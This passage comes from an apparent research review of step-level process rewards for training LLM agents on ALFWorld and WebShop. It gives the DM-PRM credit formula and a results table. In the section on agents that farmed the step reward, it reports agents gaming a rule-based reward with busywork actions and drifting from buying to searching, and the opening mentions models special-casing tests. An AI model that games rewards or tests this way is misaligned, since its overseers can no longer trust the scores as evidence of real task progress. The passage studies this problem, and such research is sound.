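These experiments did not train a policy against the scores, so they provide no evidence about hacking. The ratio could still be risky to use, because it measures whatever reinforcement learning taught the model to do. If a model learned to special-case tests, the ratio would count special-casing as progress, and so would any reward or monitor based on it.

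### Asking whether each step helped

DM-PRM, the method of Fan, Zheng and colleagues that asks a general decision model about each step, has the most detailed evidence on how agents behave after training. If $p_k$ is the decision model's probability that step $k$ made progress, training adds to the step's advantage a weight times

$$c_k = \frac{p_k - \operatorname{mean}(p)}{\max(\operatorname{std}(p),\ 0.1)}$$

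The mean and standard deviation cover all steps of the group's attempts at the same task. The credit need not sum to zero over steps that return to the same state, because it is not a difference in the chance of success. Fan, Zheng and colleagues say that it is not potential-based shaping and can change what the policy ends up learning.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on ALFWorld's household tasks and on WebShop. The table also includes GiGPO, which needs no verifier and instead compares the outcomes of attempts that pass through the same state.

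| | GRPO | GiGPO | GRPO with DM-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld success, familiar rooms (%) | 66.3 | 86.3 | 90.0 |
| ALFWorld success, new rooms (%) | 63.7 | 86.6 | 92.9 |
| WebShop success (%) | 59.1 | 66.1 | 72.2 |
| ALFWorld steps that return to a visited place (%) | 42.8 | 47.6 | 24.2 |
| ALFWorld steps that go to a new place (%) | 14.0 | 23.7 | 37.5 |
| ALFWorld steps with no effect (%) | 17.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

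In successful attempts alone, the share of steps that returned to a visited place fell from 28.9% with GRPO to 17.4% with DM-PRM. The drop in circling is therefore not just a result of having fewer failed attempts, which often consist of wandering until the 50 steps run out. The WebShop gain is less certain, because most of the test goals also occurred in training. On goals not used in training, success rose from 69.2% to 77.0%, with one run for each method.

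The decision model discourages circling because the ALFWorld question instructs it to answer "false" if a step repeats an earlier one or returns to a searched place without a reason. Before training, going to a new place scored 0.48 on average, and returning to an old one scored 0.14. Using a potential difference instead would remove the need for this instruction but would require an accurate estimate of the chance of success.

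#### Agents that farmed the step reward

Fan, Zheng and colleagues also tried replacing the decision model with a simple rule that scored a step 1 if it was valid, had an effect and did not repeat an earlier step with the same result, and 0 otherwise. The agent quickly stopped taking actions that had no effect, but then spent more of its steps looking around, checking its inventory and examining objects, which satisfy the rule without advancing the task. After 60 iterations it succeeded in 11.4% of tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO and 72.1% for DM-PRM. Each figure comes from one run, but the gaps are large and the agent's behaviour explains them.

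The decision model's scores caused a similar problem in an early WebShop experiment. The untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so buying scored only 0.08 on average, while searching scored 0.46. Training therefore favoured searching, and within three iterations attempts that ended in a purchase fell from 39 to 23 out of 128. The researchers fixed this by comparing each action only with others of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases.

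Accurate progress rewards could have the same fault. Suppose the prover would go on to buy the right product 20% of the time, but the policy's own purchases are right only 5% of the time. Buying then has an average progress of −0.15, while another search carries no penalty. The outcome reward has to be strong enough to keep the agent buying.

Fan, Zheng and colleagues checked whether agents learned to get high scores from the decision model without solving tasks. In the first 25 of 150 iterations of one ALFWorld run, a failed attempt almost never had a higher average step score than the median successful attempt. This is weak evidence, because the decision model receives the attempt's outcome before scoring its steps. The success rate is more informative, since the environment determines it independently. In ALFWorld, it reached 80% by iteration 70 and stayed there for the rest of training.
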